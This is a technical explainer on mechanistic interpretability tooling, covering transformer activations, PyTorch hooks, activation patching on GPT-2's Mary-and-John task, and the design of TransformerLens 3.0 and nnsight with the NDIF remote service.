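# Tools for inspecting transformer internals and visualising model activations

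## What there is to see inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and gives a score to every fragment that could come next. Most large language models are transformers. Developers have published the weights (the numbers set by training) of many of them, and anyone who has the weights can follow each multiplication and addition from input to output. The numbers, or vectors of numbers, that the model computes in between are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt. They are hard to interpret because they form long lists of numbers without labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how, therefore rely on software that records, alters and visualises activations.

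GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study. It is much smaller than current models but has the same basic parts, and researchers have studied its internals more thoroughly than those of almost any other language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause, and GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name almost every time. Researchers still use the task, including for the experiments in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the answer is a single token and so is easy to score.

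### One prompt, layer by layer

Text enters the model as tokens, fragments from a fixed vocabulary that are often whole words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the Mary and John prompt uses 14, one for each word and one for the comma. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. It then adds a vector for the token's position in the text, from a second table with 1,024 rows, one per position. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists these sizes as GPT-2's defaults, along with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each layer.

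The resulting grid, 14 tokens by 768 numbers, is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Many libraries call the same vector the hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and one layer affects another only through what it adds. With x for the stream, each of GPT-2's layers performs two updates:

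```
x = x + attention(norm(x))
x = x + mlp(norm(x))
```

Here "norm" is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the next computation.

Attention moves information between tokens. In each head, three weight matrices turn a token's 768 numbers into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. The head takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For 14 tokens this produces a 14 × 14 grid, the attention pattern. Everything above its diagonal is zero because GPT-2 never draws on later tokens. If the bottom row, for the final "to", has 0.6 in the column for "Mary", then the value vector for "Mary" makes up 60% of the mixture that the head computes at that position.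 A fourth matrix turns the mixture back into 768 numbers, and the layer adds the outputs of all 12 heads to the stream.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Researchers usually call the 3,072 values in the middle the transformer's neurons. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

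After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces 50,257 logits at every position. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the logits at the final "to" determine what follows the prompt, and the task uses just two of them. Researchers subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the difference.

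For this one prompt, the activations have these shapes:

| Activation | Shape | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, per layer | 14 × 768 | 10,752 |
| Queries, per layer (keys and values likewise) | 14 × 12 × 64 | 10,752 |
| Attention patterns, per layer | 12 × 14 × 14 | 2,352 |
| Attention output, per layer | 14 × 768 | 10,752 |
| MLP neurons, per layer | 14 × 3,072 | 43,008 |
| MLP output, per layer | 14 × 768 | 10,752 |
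| Logits, once | 14 × 50,257 | 703,598 |

For a 13-word sentence, that makes about 1.3 million numbers over 12 layers, before the logits. In code, the arrays usually have an extra first dimension, the batch, because the software processes several prompts together.

A single number in the residual stream, say the 412th, is rarely informative. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same. The individual coordinates are therefore largely arbitrary. Any meaning lies in directions, which are weighted combinations of all 768 numbers, and the model's files don't list which directions matter.

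### What it costs to keep them

Most studies need far more than one prompt. A million tokens is roughly 4 MB of English text. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, saving the residual stream at one layer for that text means storing about 4.1 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 8 GB, some two thousand times the size of the text. Saving all 32 layers, a common depth for a model of that width, takes about 262 GB, while the model's weights, some 7 billion parameters, fit in 14 GB.

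Attention patterns grow even faster, with the square of the text's length. At GPT-2 small's limit of 1,024 tokens, the patterns in one layer hold 12.6 million numbers, 16 times as many as the residual stream at that layer.

The same arithmetic applies to the largest published collections. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes using activations from Google's Gemma 2 models to train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the activations for eight billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB, and those for all the places and layers in the two smaller models took up about 17 PiB. The successor project, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), again collected activations at three places per layer: the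 attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives the total as about 110 petabytes of stored data.

Ordinary projects have the same problem on a smaller scale. The files behind *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), mostly hidden states, take up about 3 TB, and saving them slowed text generation substantially. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a single 1,500-token prompt, which needs nearly 2 GB for each type of activation in an 80-layer model of width 8,192.

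Instead of storing activations, researchers can recompute them whenever a study needs them. Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping their activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. That holds for a team that trains many autoencoders on the same data and has fast disks. Someone with one question about one layer is better off saving only that layer's activations and stopping the forward pass at that layer.

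### Hooks

By default a model's code returns the logits and throws almost everything else away. A hook gets around this: it is a function attached to a point in a model that runs when the computation reaches that point and can read or replace the value there. PyTorch, the library in which researchers write most of their transformer code, has hooks built in. The following lines work on the MLP block in layer 5 of GPT-2 (layer numbers start at 0):

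```python
saved = {}

def read(module, inputs, output):
    saved["mlp_5"] = output.detach().clone()   # no return value: the run continues unchanged

def silence(module, inputs, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)            # the returned value replaces the output

mlp = model.transformer.h[5].mlp
handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(read)
model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

Passing `silence` instead of `read` would run the model with that block switched off. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the output. This rule is in the reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a variant that attaches one hook to every module at once.

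The last line of the code, which removes the hook, is easy to forget, but a hook left attached silently alters or slows every later run. Neel Nanda, who wrote the library TransformerLens, warns in its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that an error halfway through a run can also leave hooks attached. Plain PyTorch hooks capture only a module's inputs and outputs, so they can miss the attention pattern, which is computed inside a module.

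### Reading and intervening

The two functions in the code do different scientific work. The first only reads. The second is an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation during a run, made to see how the output changes. Developers of newer tools keep the two apart as well: *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for the inference engine vLLM, calls them passive and active programming. (An inference engine is software that runs a language model quickly for many requests at once.)

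Reading activations without intervening on them yields only correlations. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and it can tell from the stream at the second token, in every layer, that the name there is Mary. The embedding for "Mary" entered the stream at that position before the first layer, and according to Elhage and colleagues, information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. The probe would therefore succeed whether or not anything downstream used the name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes the same point about probes in general and about attention maps, which indicate where information may flow but don't show that the prediction depends on it. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) also states that evidence is correlational without an intervention.

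Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Setting an activation to zero, called zero ablation, removes everything it carried, relevant or not. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and substituted averages over similar sentences instead. If an ablation changes the output, the activation had some effect, but it may have helped keep the sentence grammatical rather than choose the name.

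### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more targeted intervention: it inserts an activation recorded on one input into a run on another input. The literature also calls it causal tracing or interchange intervention. It starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. For Mary and John, the clean prompt is the original and the corrupted prompt changes a single word:

- Clean: When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to (Mary)
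- Corrupted: When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to (John)

The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and overwrites one activation, for instance the residual stream at the start of layer 6 at the last token, with the saved one. The rest of the run proceeds from there as usual. If the model now leans towards "Mary", the inserted vector carried information that decides the answer. To put a number on it, researchers compare the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" in the three runs:

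```
score = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In the TransformerLens notebook, which uses a nearly identical pair of sentences, the difference is 4.28 for the clean run and −2.74 for the corrupted one, so a patch that raised it to 0.77 would score 0.5.

Repeating this for 12 layers and 14 positions gives a grid of 168 scores. Much of the grid is predictable. The prompts first differ at the tenth token, and GPT-2's computation at each position doesn't use later tokens, so the two runs are identical at the first nine positions in every layer and patching there must score 0. At the start of layer 0, the tenth position must score 1 because it holds the only difference. After the last layer, only the final token can affect the answer. The experiment adds information about where, between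 the first layer and the last, the information moves from the tenth token to the final one.

The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the procedure above denoising, which tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the original activations were necessary. If a component C needs the right input from both A and B to produce the answer, restoring only one of them has no effect, so denoising misses both. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If A or B is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising misses them. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Some attention heads take over when a researcher disables others, which makes the disabled heads look less important than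 they are.

A patch can also detect only what differs between the two prompts. In the pair above, the right answer changes from Mary to John, and its position changes from the first name in the sentence to the second, so components that track either the name or its position will respond. Starting the corrupted prompt with "When John and Mary" keeps the answer in first position and isolates the name. Neither version will find a component that only registers that some name occurs twice, because a name occurs twice in every one of these prompts. Finding that component requires a corrupted prompt in which the giver is someone other than Mary or John. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared ways of corrupting the prompt and of scoring the result, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components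 matter. Any finding also covers only the kind of prompt tested.

### Access, display and reduction

Software for this work has three jobs. The first is to give users access to activations and, where possible, let them change them. TransformerLens, nnsight and the plug-ins for inference engines serve as examples here because they make different trade-offs between how much of a model they expose, how large a model they can handle and how fast it runs.

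The second job is to display the activations, and the best way to do that depends on their type. An attention pattern is already a grid with a token on each side, so viewers such as BertViz can draw it with little change. A residual-stream vector, such as the 768-dimensional ones in the tutorial *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines*, has no such natural picture. InTraVisTo translates the vectors into words from the vocabulary, Neuronpedia shows them as features with examples of the text that activates each one, and circuit-tracer draws a graph of how features contribute to one another and to the output.

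Reduction to two dimensions turns every vector into a dot on a plane, so that thousands of them fit into one picture. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all do this, each with its own distortions. Most readers see the result in published maps of language-model activations.

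## TransformerLens, from rewritten models to wrapped ones

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in the README that there was plenty of good open-source software for running and training language models, but very little for inspecting their internals. Much of the interface follows Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah built at Anthropic. Nanda wanted researchers to get from an experiment idea to a result as quickly as possible. To make this possible across models, contributors spent several years rewriting every architecture the library supported. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps the original models instead.

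### One transformer for every model

The PyTorch hook in the previous section is attached to `model.transformer.h[5].mlp`, a path that works for GPT-2 but not for most other models. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives the example of Llama, whose layers are under `model.model.layers`. Hook code written for one model therefore tends to fail on others.

TransformerLens got around this with its own transformer implementation, HookedTransformer. Contributors added options for each architecture, and a loading function reshaped the published weights and copied them in. GPT-2's original code, for example, computes the queries, keys and values of all heads in a layer with one large matrix. HookedTransformer uses three arrays of shape 12 × 768 × 64 per layer, so the query weights of head 8 are `W_Q[8]`. A researcher could repeat an analysis on another model by changing the model name in the loading call.

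Because Nanda controlled the model code, he could also put a hook point around every activation, including the attention pattern. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook point is a module that returns its input unchanged and has a fixed name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_q`, so ordinary PyTorch hooks can attach to it.

The demonstration notebook has a toy network small enough to check by hand. Its first layer squares the input and adds 3, and its second squares the result and subtracts 4. Most uses of the library need only `run_with_cache`, which returns every activation, and `run_with_hooks`, which changes some of them for a single run.

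```python
out, cache = model.run_with_cache(torch.tensor(5.0))
# hook_in 5, layer1.hook_square 25, hook_mid 28, layer2.hook_square 784, hook_out 780

def set_to_ten(value, hook):
    return torch.tensor(10.0)

model.run_with_hooks(torch.tensor(5.0), fwd_hooks=[("hook_mid", set_to_ten)])
# 10 squared, minus 4: 96
```

The calls for GPT-2 small are the same:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
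prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"]      # residual stream entering layer 5: 1 × 15 × 768
cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]   # attention patterns: 1 × 12 × 15 × 15

def silence_head_8(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0             # axes: batch, token, head, the head's 64 numbers
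    return value

model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", silence_head_8)])
```

To save memory, `run_with_cache` also accepts `names_filter`, which restricts what it stores, and `stop_at_layer`, which ends the run early.

In the TransformerLens notebook, silencing this head on a 33-token sentence raises GPT-2's loss from 3.999 to 5.453. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so the geometric mean of that probability falls by a factor of about 4.3. The text around the example refers to head 7, but the code silences index 8, and anyone repeating the experiment should follow the code.

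In the notebook's patching experiment, the information that determines the answer stays at the second mention of the giver's name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final token.

The arrays above have 15 positions for a 14-token prompt because TransformerLens by default puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head, and in practice it often goes to the first token. The extra token can change the model's output a lot. In the notebook, for a prompt that starts "Claire and Mary went to the shops", the logit difference in favour of the right name is 6.754 with the token and 2.782 without it. The token also causes off-by-one errors when users count positions in the original text, and users who build a prompt from separately tokenised pieces have to switch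 it off for all but the first piece.

### The algebra of weight processing

HookedTransformer also changes the weights as it loads them, unless the user turns this off. The aim is a model that computes the same probabilities with fewer complications in between. Most of the complications come from layer normalisation. For a residual-stream vector x, it computes

```
x̂     = (x − mean(x)) / std(x)
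LN(x) = γ ⊙ x̂ + β
```

where γ and β are learned vectors of 768 numbers each and ⊙ multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. A linear map with matrix W and bias b always follows, and since γ and β are fixed after training, they can move into it:

```
W·LN(x) + b = W·(diag(γ)·x̂ + β) + b
            = [W·diag(γ)]·x̂ + [b + W·β]
```

The first bracket is the new matrix and the second is the new bias. Suppose x̂ is (1, −1), γ is (2, 0.5), β is (1, 0), and W has the single row (3, 4) with no bias. The original calculation gives LN(x) = (3, −0.5) and then 9 − 2 = 7. The folded matrix is (6, 2) and the folded bias is 3, so the new calculation gives 6 − 2 + 3 = 7. TransformerLens puts the vector on the left of the matrix, so in its code γ scales rows instead of columns. The division by the standard deviation can't be folded because it depends on the input and isn't linear.

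In three further steps, TransformerLens removes quantities that don't affect the probabilities. The first step removes the mean from what each matrix writes to the residual stream. Every layer subtracts the stream's mean before doing anything else, so no component can influence a later one by adding the same number to all 768 coordinates. The second step moves the biases of the value vectors into one bias per layer. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its value bias adds the same vector to its output whatever the weights are.

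The third step centres the unembedding matrix by subtracting the average of its 50,257 token vectors from each of them. At any given position this lowers all the logits by the same amount c, which softmax ignores:

```
exp(l_i − c) / Σ_j exp(l_j − c) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)
```

The factor exp(−c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Without this step, a component that raised every logit by 2 would look influential even though it left the output probabilities unchanged. This is the reason given in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module.

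Direct logit attribution is the clearest case of an analysis that needs all this. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logit difference for Mary and John in the processed model splits into one term per contribution from an embedding, head or MLP block:

```
logit(Mary) − logit(John) = Σ_c (u_Mary − u_John)·c / σ + (b_Mary − b_John)
```

Here c runs over the contributions, u is a token's column in the unembedding matrix, b is its bias, and σ is the standard deviation of the final stream. With the raw weights, the same formula would leave out γ and give every term the wrong size. The terms measure only direct effects on the logits. A head that acts through a later head may score near zero, and a head with a large term may have a backup that would replace it if it were removed. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a similar library for another kind of model, calls it a recurring mistake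 in interpretability to report such contributions as causes.

Folding can also reveal structure. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, but folding gives it one from the β of the final normalisation, and in the TransformerLens notebook this bias tracks how common each token is. The comma gets +7.03, " the" gets +6.98, and the rare token " RandomRedditor" gets −3.83. " John" gets 2.90 and " Mary" 1.60, so before any layer has contributed anything specific to the prompt, " John" is about 3.7 times as likely as " Mary". By the notebook's estimate, this difference of 1.30 is a third of the effect of the whole circuit that solves the task. Patching scores are unaffected because the same constant is in all three runs and cancels. A study of raw logit differences should use prompts in which each name is the right answer equally often.

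In exact arithmetic the processed GPT-2 gives the same probabilities as the original, but several of its activations differ:

| Activation | After the default processing |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys, attention patterns, MLP neurons | Unchanged |
| Value vectors and their mixtures | Without the value bias |
| Normalised input to each layer | Without γ and β |
| Residual stream | Each vector's mean removed |
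| Logits | Shifted by one constant per position |

A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's residual stream therefore receives slightly different vectors from HookedTransformer. The library changes less in models with RMSNorm, a variant that Llama and many newer models use. RMSNorm has no β, so the library can fold only γ. Because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, centring the matrices that write to the stream would change what the model computes.

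### What the rewriting cost

For each new architecture, developers had to rewrite the forward pass inside TransformerLens and check it against the original. In their funding request on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, the TransformerLens developers give this work as the reason for a new design. Support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, recalls a growing number of open requests for specific models. Dumas adds that a rewritten model can't use the optimisations made for a particular architecture.

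TransformerLens's high-level functions assume that a model has a matrix that maps to a vocabulary. A reward model gives a whole answer a single score and has no such matrix, so *reward-lens* bypasses TransformerLens.

Rewriting also introduced errors. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 brought a number of models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where the original code is usually found. It also fixed odd outputs that the Bloom models gave when TransformerLens reused keys and values from earlier tokens. Anyone who had studied an affected model with an earlier version had unknowingly studied a slightly different model from the original.

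Small discrepancies are hard to judge because a bug and accumulated rounding error can look the same. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide recommends rerunning both versions with 64-bit numbers. A gap caused by rounding will shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug will stay the same size.

Even rounding errors can have visible effects in mixture-of-experts models. These models replace the MLP block with several alternatives, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest. Mistral's Mixtral uses two of eight. If the second- and third-ranked experts score 0.4121 and 0.4120, an error of 0.0002 can swap them. The token then goes through a different expert, which changes its vector from that point on. Folding is mathematically exact, but at low precision it adds to the problem because the product of W and γ has to be rounded before storage.

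TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of Mixtral in half precision in which the absolute error of the logits, compared with the default model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that size is harmless for most purposes, since it changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 0.2%, and the logit differences in the name task are thousands of times larger. But a few tokens can have much larger errors even when the standard deviation is small, and the swapped experts make this likely. The documentation's remedies are to skip weight processing or to use more precise numbers.

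### TransformerBridge

Jonah Larson, who took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, announced version 3.0 on April 17. Its main change is TransformerBridge, designed largely by the previous maintainer, Bryce Meyer. TransformerBridge runs the original Hugging Face model and adds the library's hook points around its parts. Each architecture has an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies which part of the original model corresponds to the embedding, the attention heads, the MLP block and so on.

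```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()     # optional: the old weight processing
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
cache["blocks.5.hook_in"]             # formerly blocks.5.hook_resid_pre
```

At release the bridge supported 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. This covered about 9,000 models, because many models on Hugging Face share an architecture and one adapter serves them all. A supported model has not necessarily been verified, and the library's registry lookup returns "supported" and "verified" as separate values, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. To be verified, a model needs a perfect score on the tests comparing its forward pass with the original, and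 at least 75% on the tests of its hooks and of its weight processing.

Adapters have since become quick to write. The commit log for TransformerLens, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, includes a batch of adapters from mid-2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as co-author. The adapter for MiniMax-M2 reproduced the original model's logits exactly on a tiny test model, but the full-size versions, with over 100 billion parameters, stayed unverified for lack of hardware.

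The same log shows that the bridge still rewrites parts of the attention calculation to expose the values inside it. While adding GLM-4.7-Flash, contributors found that the bridge's version of one attention type ignored a setting for how the model encodes token positions, and that the result was off by about 0.005. The fix also corrected the path for testing DeepSeek-V3's components. A user who depends on a value from inside attention has reason to compare it with the original model's value, even when the final logits match.

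### Raw or processed weights

The bridge leaves the weights unchanged by default, so its logits and activations match Hugging Face's. This is the change most likely to cause problems for someone moving an old notebook to version 3. If they update only the loading call, direct logit attribution still runs without an error, but it uses the raw weights and gives wrong attributions.

Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends it for direct logit attribution, for the logit lens (which reads a middle layer's hidden state as next-token scores) and for studying the size of residual-stream vectors. Raw weights are better for generating text and for any comparison with the original model. Setting `no_processing=True` gives the old hook names with the raw weights, which helps determine whether an error comes from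 the wrapper or from the processing. Getting the raw weights back after processing requires reloading the model, and the documentation warns against calling the function twice.

The old names don't refer to the same thing in every model. In OLMo 2, which normalises after attention instead of before it, some of the names for a layer's input refer to the residual stream at a different point. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 compress keys and values together, so they don't have the separate names for the inputs to queries, keys and values. The new names can be unclear too. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. These vectors differ because the residual stream also includes everything earlier layers wrote. Adding the block's input to the attention output shows which one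 the hook returns.

### What was missing at release

Version 3.0 dropped four loading options that HookedTransformer had: `n_devices` (which split a model across several GPUs), `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers` and `n_ctx` (which set the maximum text length). Larson planned to add multi-GPU loading and support for quantised models, whose weights take up fewer bits, over the following three months.

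The migration guide still describes multi-GPU loading as unsettled, but the API page again lists `n_devices` and `n_ctx`, along with `device_map` and `max_memory`, which control how Hugging Face spreads a model over the available hardware. The commit log also contains a merged change titled "Multigpu boot transformers". Where the two pages differ, the API page is more reliable because the project generates it from the code. It also explains that users can load a quantised model with Hugging Face's own tools and pass it to the bridge. The other two options have not returned.

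Two details on that page matter for large models. The bridge loads weights as 32-bit numbers by default, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 280 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. A run can stop early but can't start from a middle layer, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. An experiment that changes only layer 60 therefore has to compute the 60 layers before it on every run.

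HookedTransformer keeps working throughout version 3, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. Old projects that still run can stay on it for now. However, according to the contributing guide, the maintainers have switched off its acceptance tests, which run full models from end to end, so changes to its internals reach users with little checking.

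## nnsight and the remote study of large models

nnsight, a Python library from a group at Northeastern University, was designed from the start to wrap a model's original implementation, which TransformerLens began doing with Hugging Face models in 2026. It accepts any PyTorch model, and the user writes an experiment as ordinary Python inside a `with` block. The same group runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that executes these blocks on models too large for the user's own machine.

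The nnsight project began with a concern about the size of the models used in interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked at the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Much better models were available to download, but they were hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about 1 TB of GPU memory, spread over several machines, and the researcher has to make the experiment work with the software that splits the model across them.

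### One trace, step by step

nnsight's README for version 0.8.4, which dates from November 2026, opens with an example close to this one:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)   # load the weights now

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
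    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(hidden.shape)    # 1 × 10 × 768
```

Python doesn't run the three indented lines in the usual way. According to nnsight's guide for AI agents, which covers version 0.5 and later, the library leaves the block before its first line runs, reads the source code, compiles it into a function and starts that function in a second thread. The two threads take turns:

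1. The function reaches `h[0].output`, which doesn't exist yet, and pauses.
2. The model computes the embeddings and layer 0. A PyTorch hook passes the layer's output to the function.
3. The function overwrites the output with zeros, moves on to `h[6].output` and pauses again.
4. The model runs layers 1 to 6 on the zeros. Another hook passes on the result, and the function saves it.
5. The model finishes, and the function saves the logits.

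Anything without `.save()` disappears when the block ends.

The first line of the experiment removes more than the hook example did. In that example, zeroing the output of GPT-2's MLP block removed only what the block would have added to the residual stream. A whole GPT-2 layer returns the stream itself, so zeroing its output also erases the embeddings and position vectors. Layer 1 then receives the same zero vector at all ten positions. Every later layer does the same calculation at each position, because averaging identical value vectors gives the same result whatever the attention weights are. `hidden` therefore contains ten copies of one vector, and any other ten-token prompt would give the same logits. To leave out only what layer 1 adds, the user can pass layer 0's output to `model.transformer.h[1].skip()`, which makes it the output of layer 1 as well.

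TransformerLens would return 11 positions here because it adds an extra token at the start, so the two libraries can give different results for the same prompt even when neither has a bug.

Activation patching needs two prompts, and nnsight can run both in one batch. Each `invoke` block sees only its own prompt. For the Mary and John pair, the following code inserts the clean residual stream at the start of layer 6, at the last token, into the corrupted run:

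```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)
    with tracer.invoke(clean):
        saved = model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1]
        barrier()
    with tracer.invoke(corrupted):
        barrier()
        model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1] = saved
        patched = model.output.logits[:, -1].save()
```

Both blocks use the output of layer 5, so the second must wait for the first to store its value. Without the barrier, Python raises an error that `saved` is not defined.

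In nnsight, `.source` gives access to values inside a module by rewriting the module's forward function to expose the input and output of each function call within it. Users usually need it to get attention weights.

### From a graph to running code

In the 2024 paper's design, by contrast, values inside the block were placeholders, or proxies. Each operation on them added a node to what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues called an intervention graph, and nothing ran until the block was complete.

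Their formal description starts from the model's own computation graph, with variable nodes V for values and apply nodes A for operations. The user's edit is a second, smaller graph with nodes V′ and A′. Two sets of edges connect them:

```
getters ⊆ V × A′     (a value in the model feeds an operation in the edit)
setters ⊆ V′ × A     (a value in the edit feeds an operation in the model)
```

The paper's example runs Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt "The truth is the". A getter reads the values of the MLP neurons in layer 16, the edit sets three of them to 10 at the last token, and a setter returns the result to the model, which then continues with "lie" or something similar. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit can't, for instance, set the output of layer 0 to a value computed from layer 6 in the same run.

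A graph of this kind is data that users can store as a JSON file, keep under version control and send to another computer. But the developers had to wrap all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations to record them, and users could not look at a value while writing the code that used it. PyTorch's fake tensors, which have a shape and a type but no contents, caught some mistakes early. *vLLM Lens*, a post about a later tool for inference engines, still describes the graph approach as "challenging to debug".

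Version 0.4 of nnsight, from early 2025, allowed ordinary `if` statements and `for` loops inside the tracing block. Version 0.5 then replaced the proxies in the block with real tensors. NDIF (2025) announced a prerelease of 0.5 on June 20, 2025, with the phrase "no more proxies!", and nnsight had reached version 0.5.6 by the end of September, according to its release notes. Version 0.8.4 still uses real tensors.

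Since the change, code must read values in the order in which the model computes them, whereas a graph can list its readings in any order as long as there is no loop. If the code reads layer 5 and then tries to read layer 2, layer 2 has already passed, and nnsight either raises an `OutOfOrderError` or hangs.

pyvene, a library by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, still treats an intervention as data. Dumas describes it as declarative: the user specifies which layer and component to change and how, and the library attaches the hooks. Such a specification is easy to share, and repeating it for another layer takes one changed number. It suits standard interventions, such as swapping an activation between two prompts. If the next step depends on a value the experiment has just read, plain Python is more convenient. The choice isn't exclusive, since Wu also implemented pyvene on top of nnsight, according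 to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

### Running the trace on NDIF

To run a trace on NDIF, the user registers for a key and adds one argument:

```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")    # structure only, no weights

with model.trace("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", remote=True):
    middle = model.model.layers[15].output.save()
```

The local copy of the model has module names and shapes but no weights, so a laptop is enough. The request waits in a queue for the chosen model, which is already in GPU memory. In the 2024 architecture, a very large model was split over many GPUs. Each GPU received the whole intervention graph and ran it on its own slice of the weights, and the first GPU collected the results.

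With `remote=True`, `.save()` also determines which values are sent over the network. At 60 MB per second, downloading the nearly 2 GB of residual stream from the 1,500-token prompt mentioned earlier would take more than half a minute. If the user computes the difference between two logits inside the block and saves only that, the download is only a few bytes. nnsight also has sessions, which combine several traces into one request. A user running a patching study can then take an activation from the first trace and insert it in the third without downloading it or queuing again. Users need to be careful with lists, because a list created outside a remote block stays empty.

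Anthropic's internal tool Garcon let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered it unsafe for several people to share a model this way, so each Garcon user needed a separate copy. They presented the intervention graph as the solution because it describes a limited set of operations and leaves the shared model unchanged. That argument doesn't apply to nnsight 0.5, which NDIF advertised as able to run any code inside the block, so the service now has to restrict that code some other way.

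NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* currently lists four models: Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J 6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* adds other sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models. Users can also have models deployed on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The selection changes, and `nnsight.ndif_status()` returns the current list. All the models named here came out in 2025 or earlier, so the gap that motivated the project hasn't closed.

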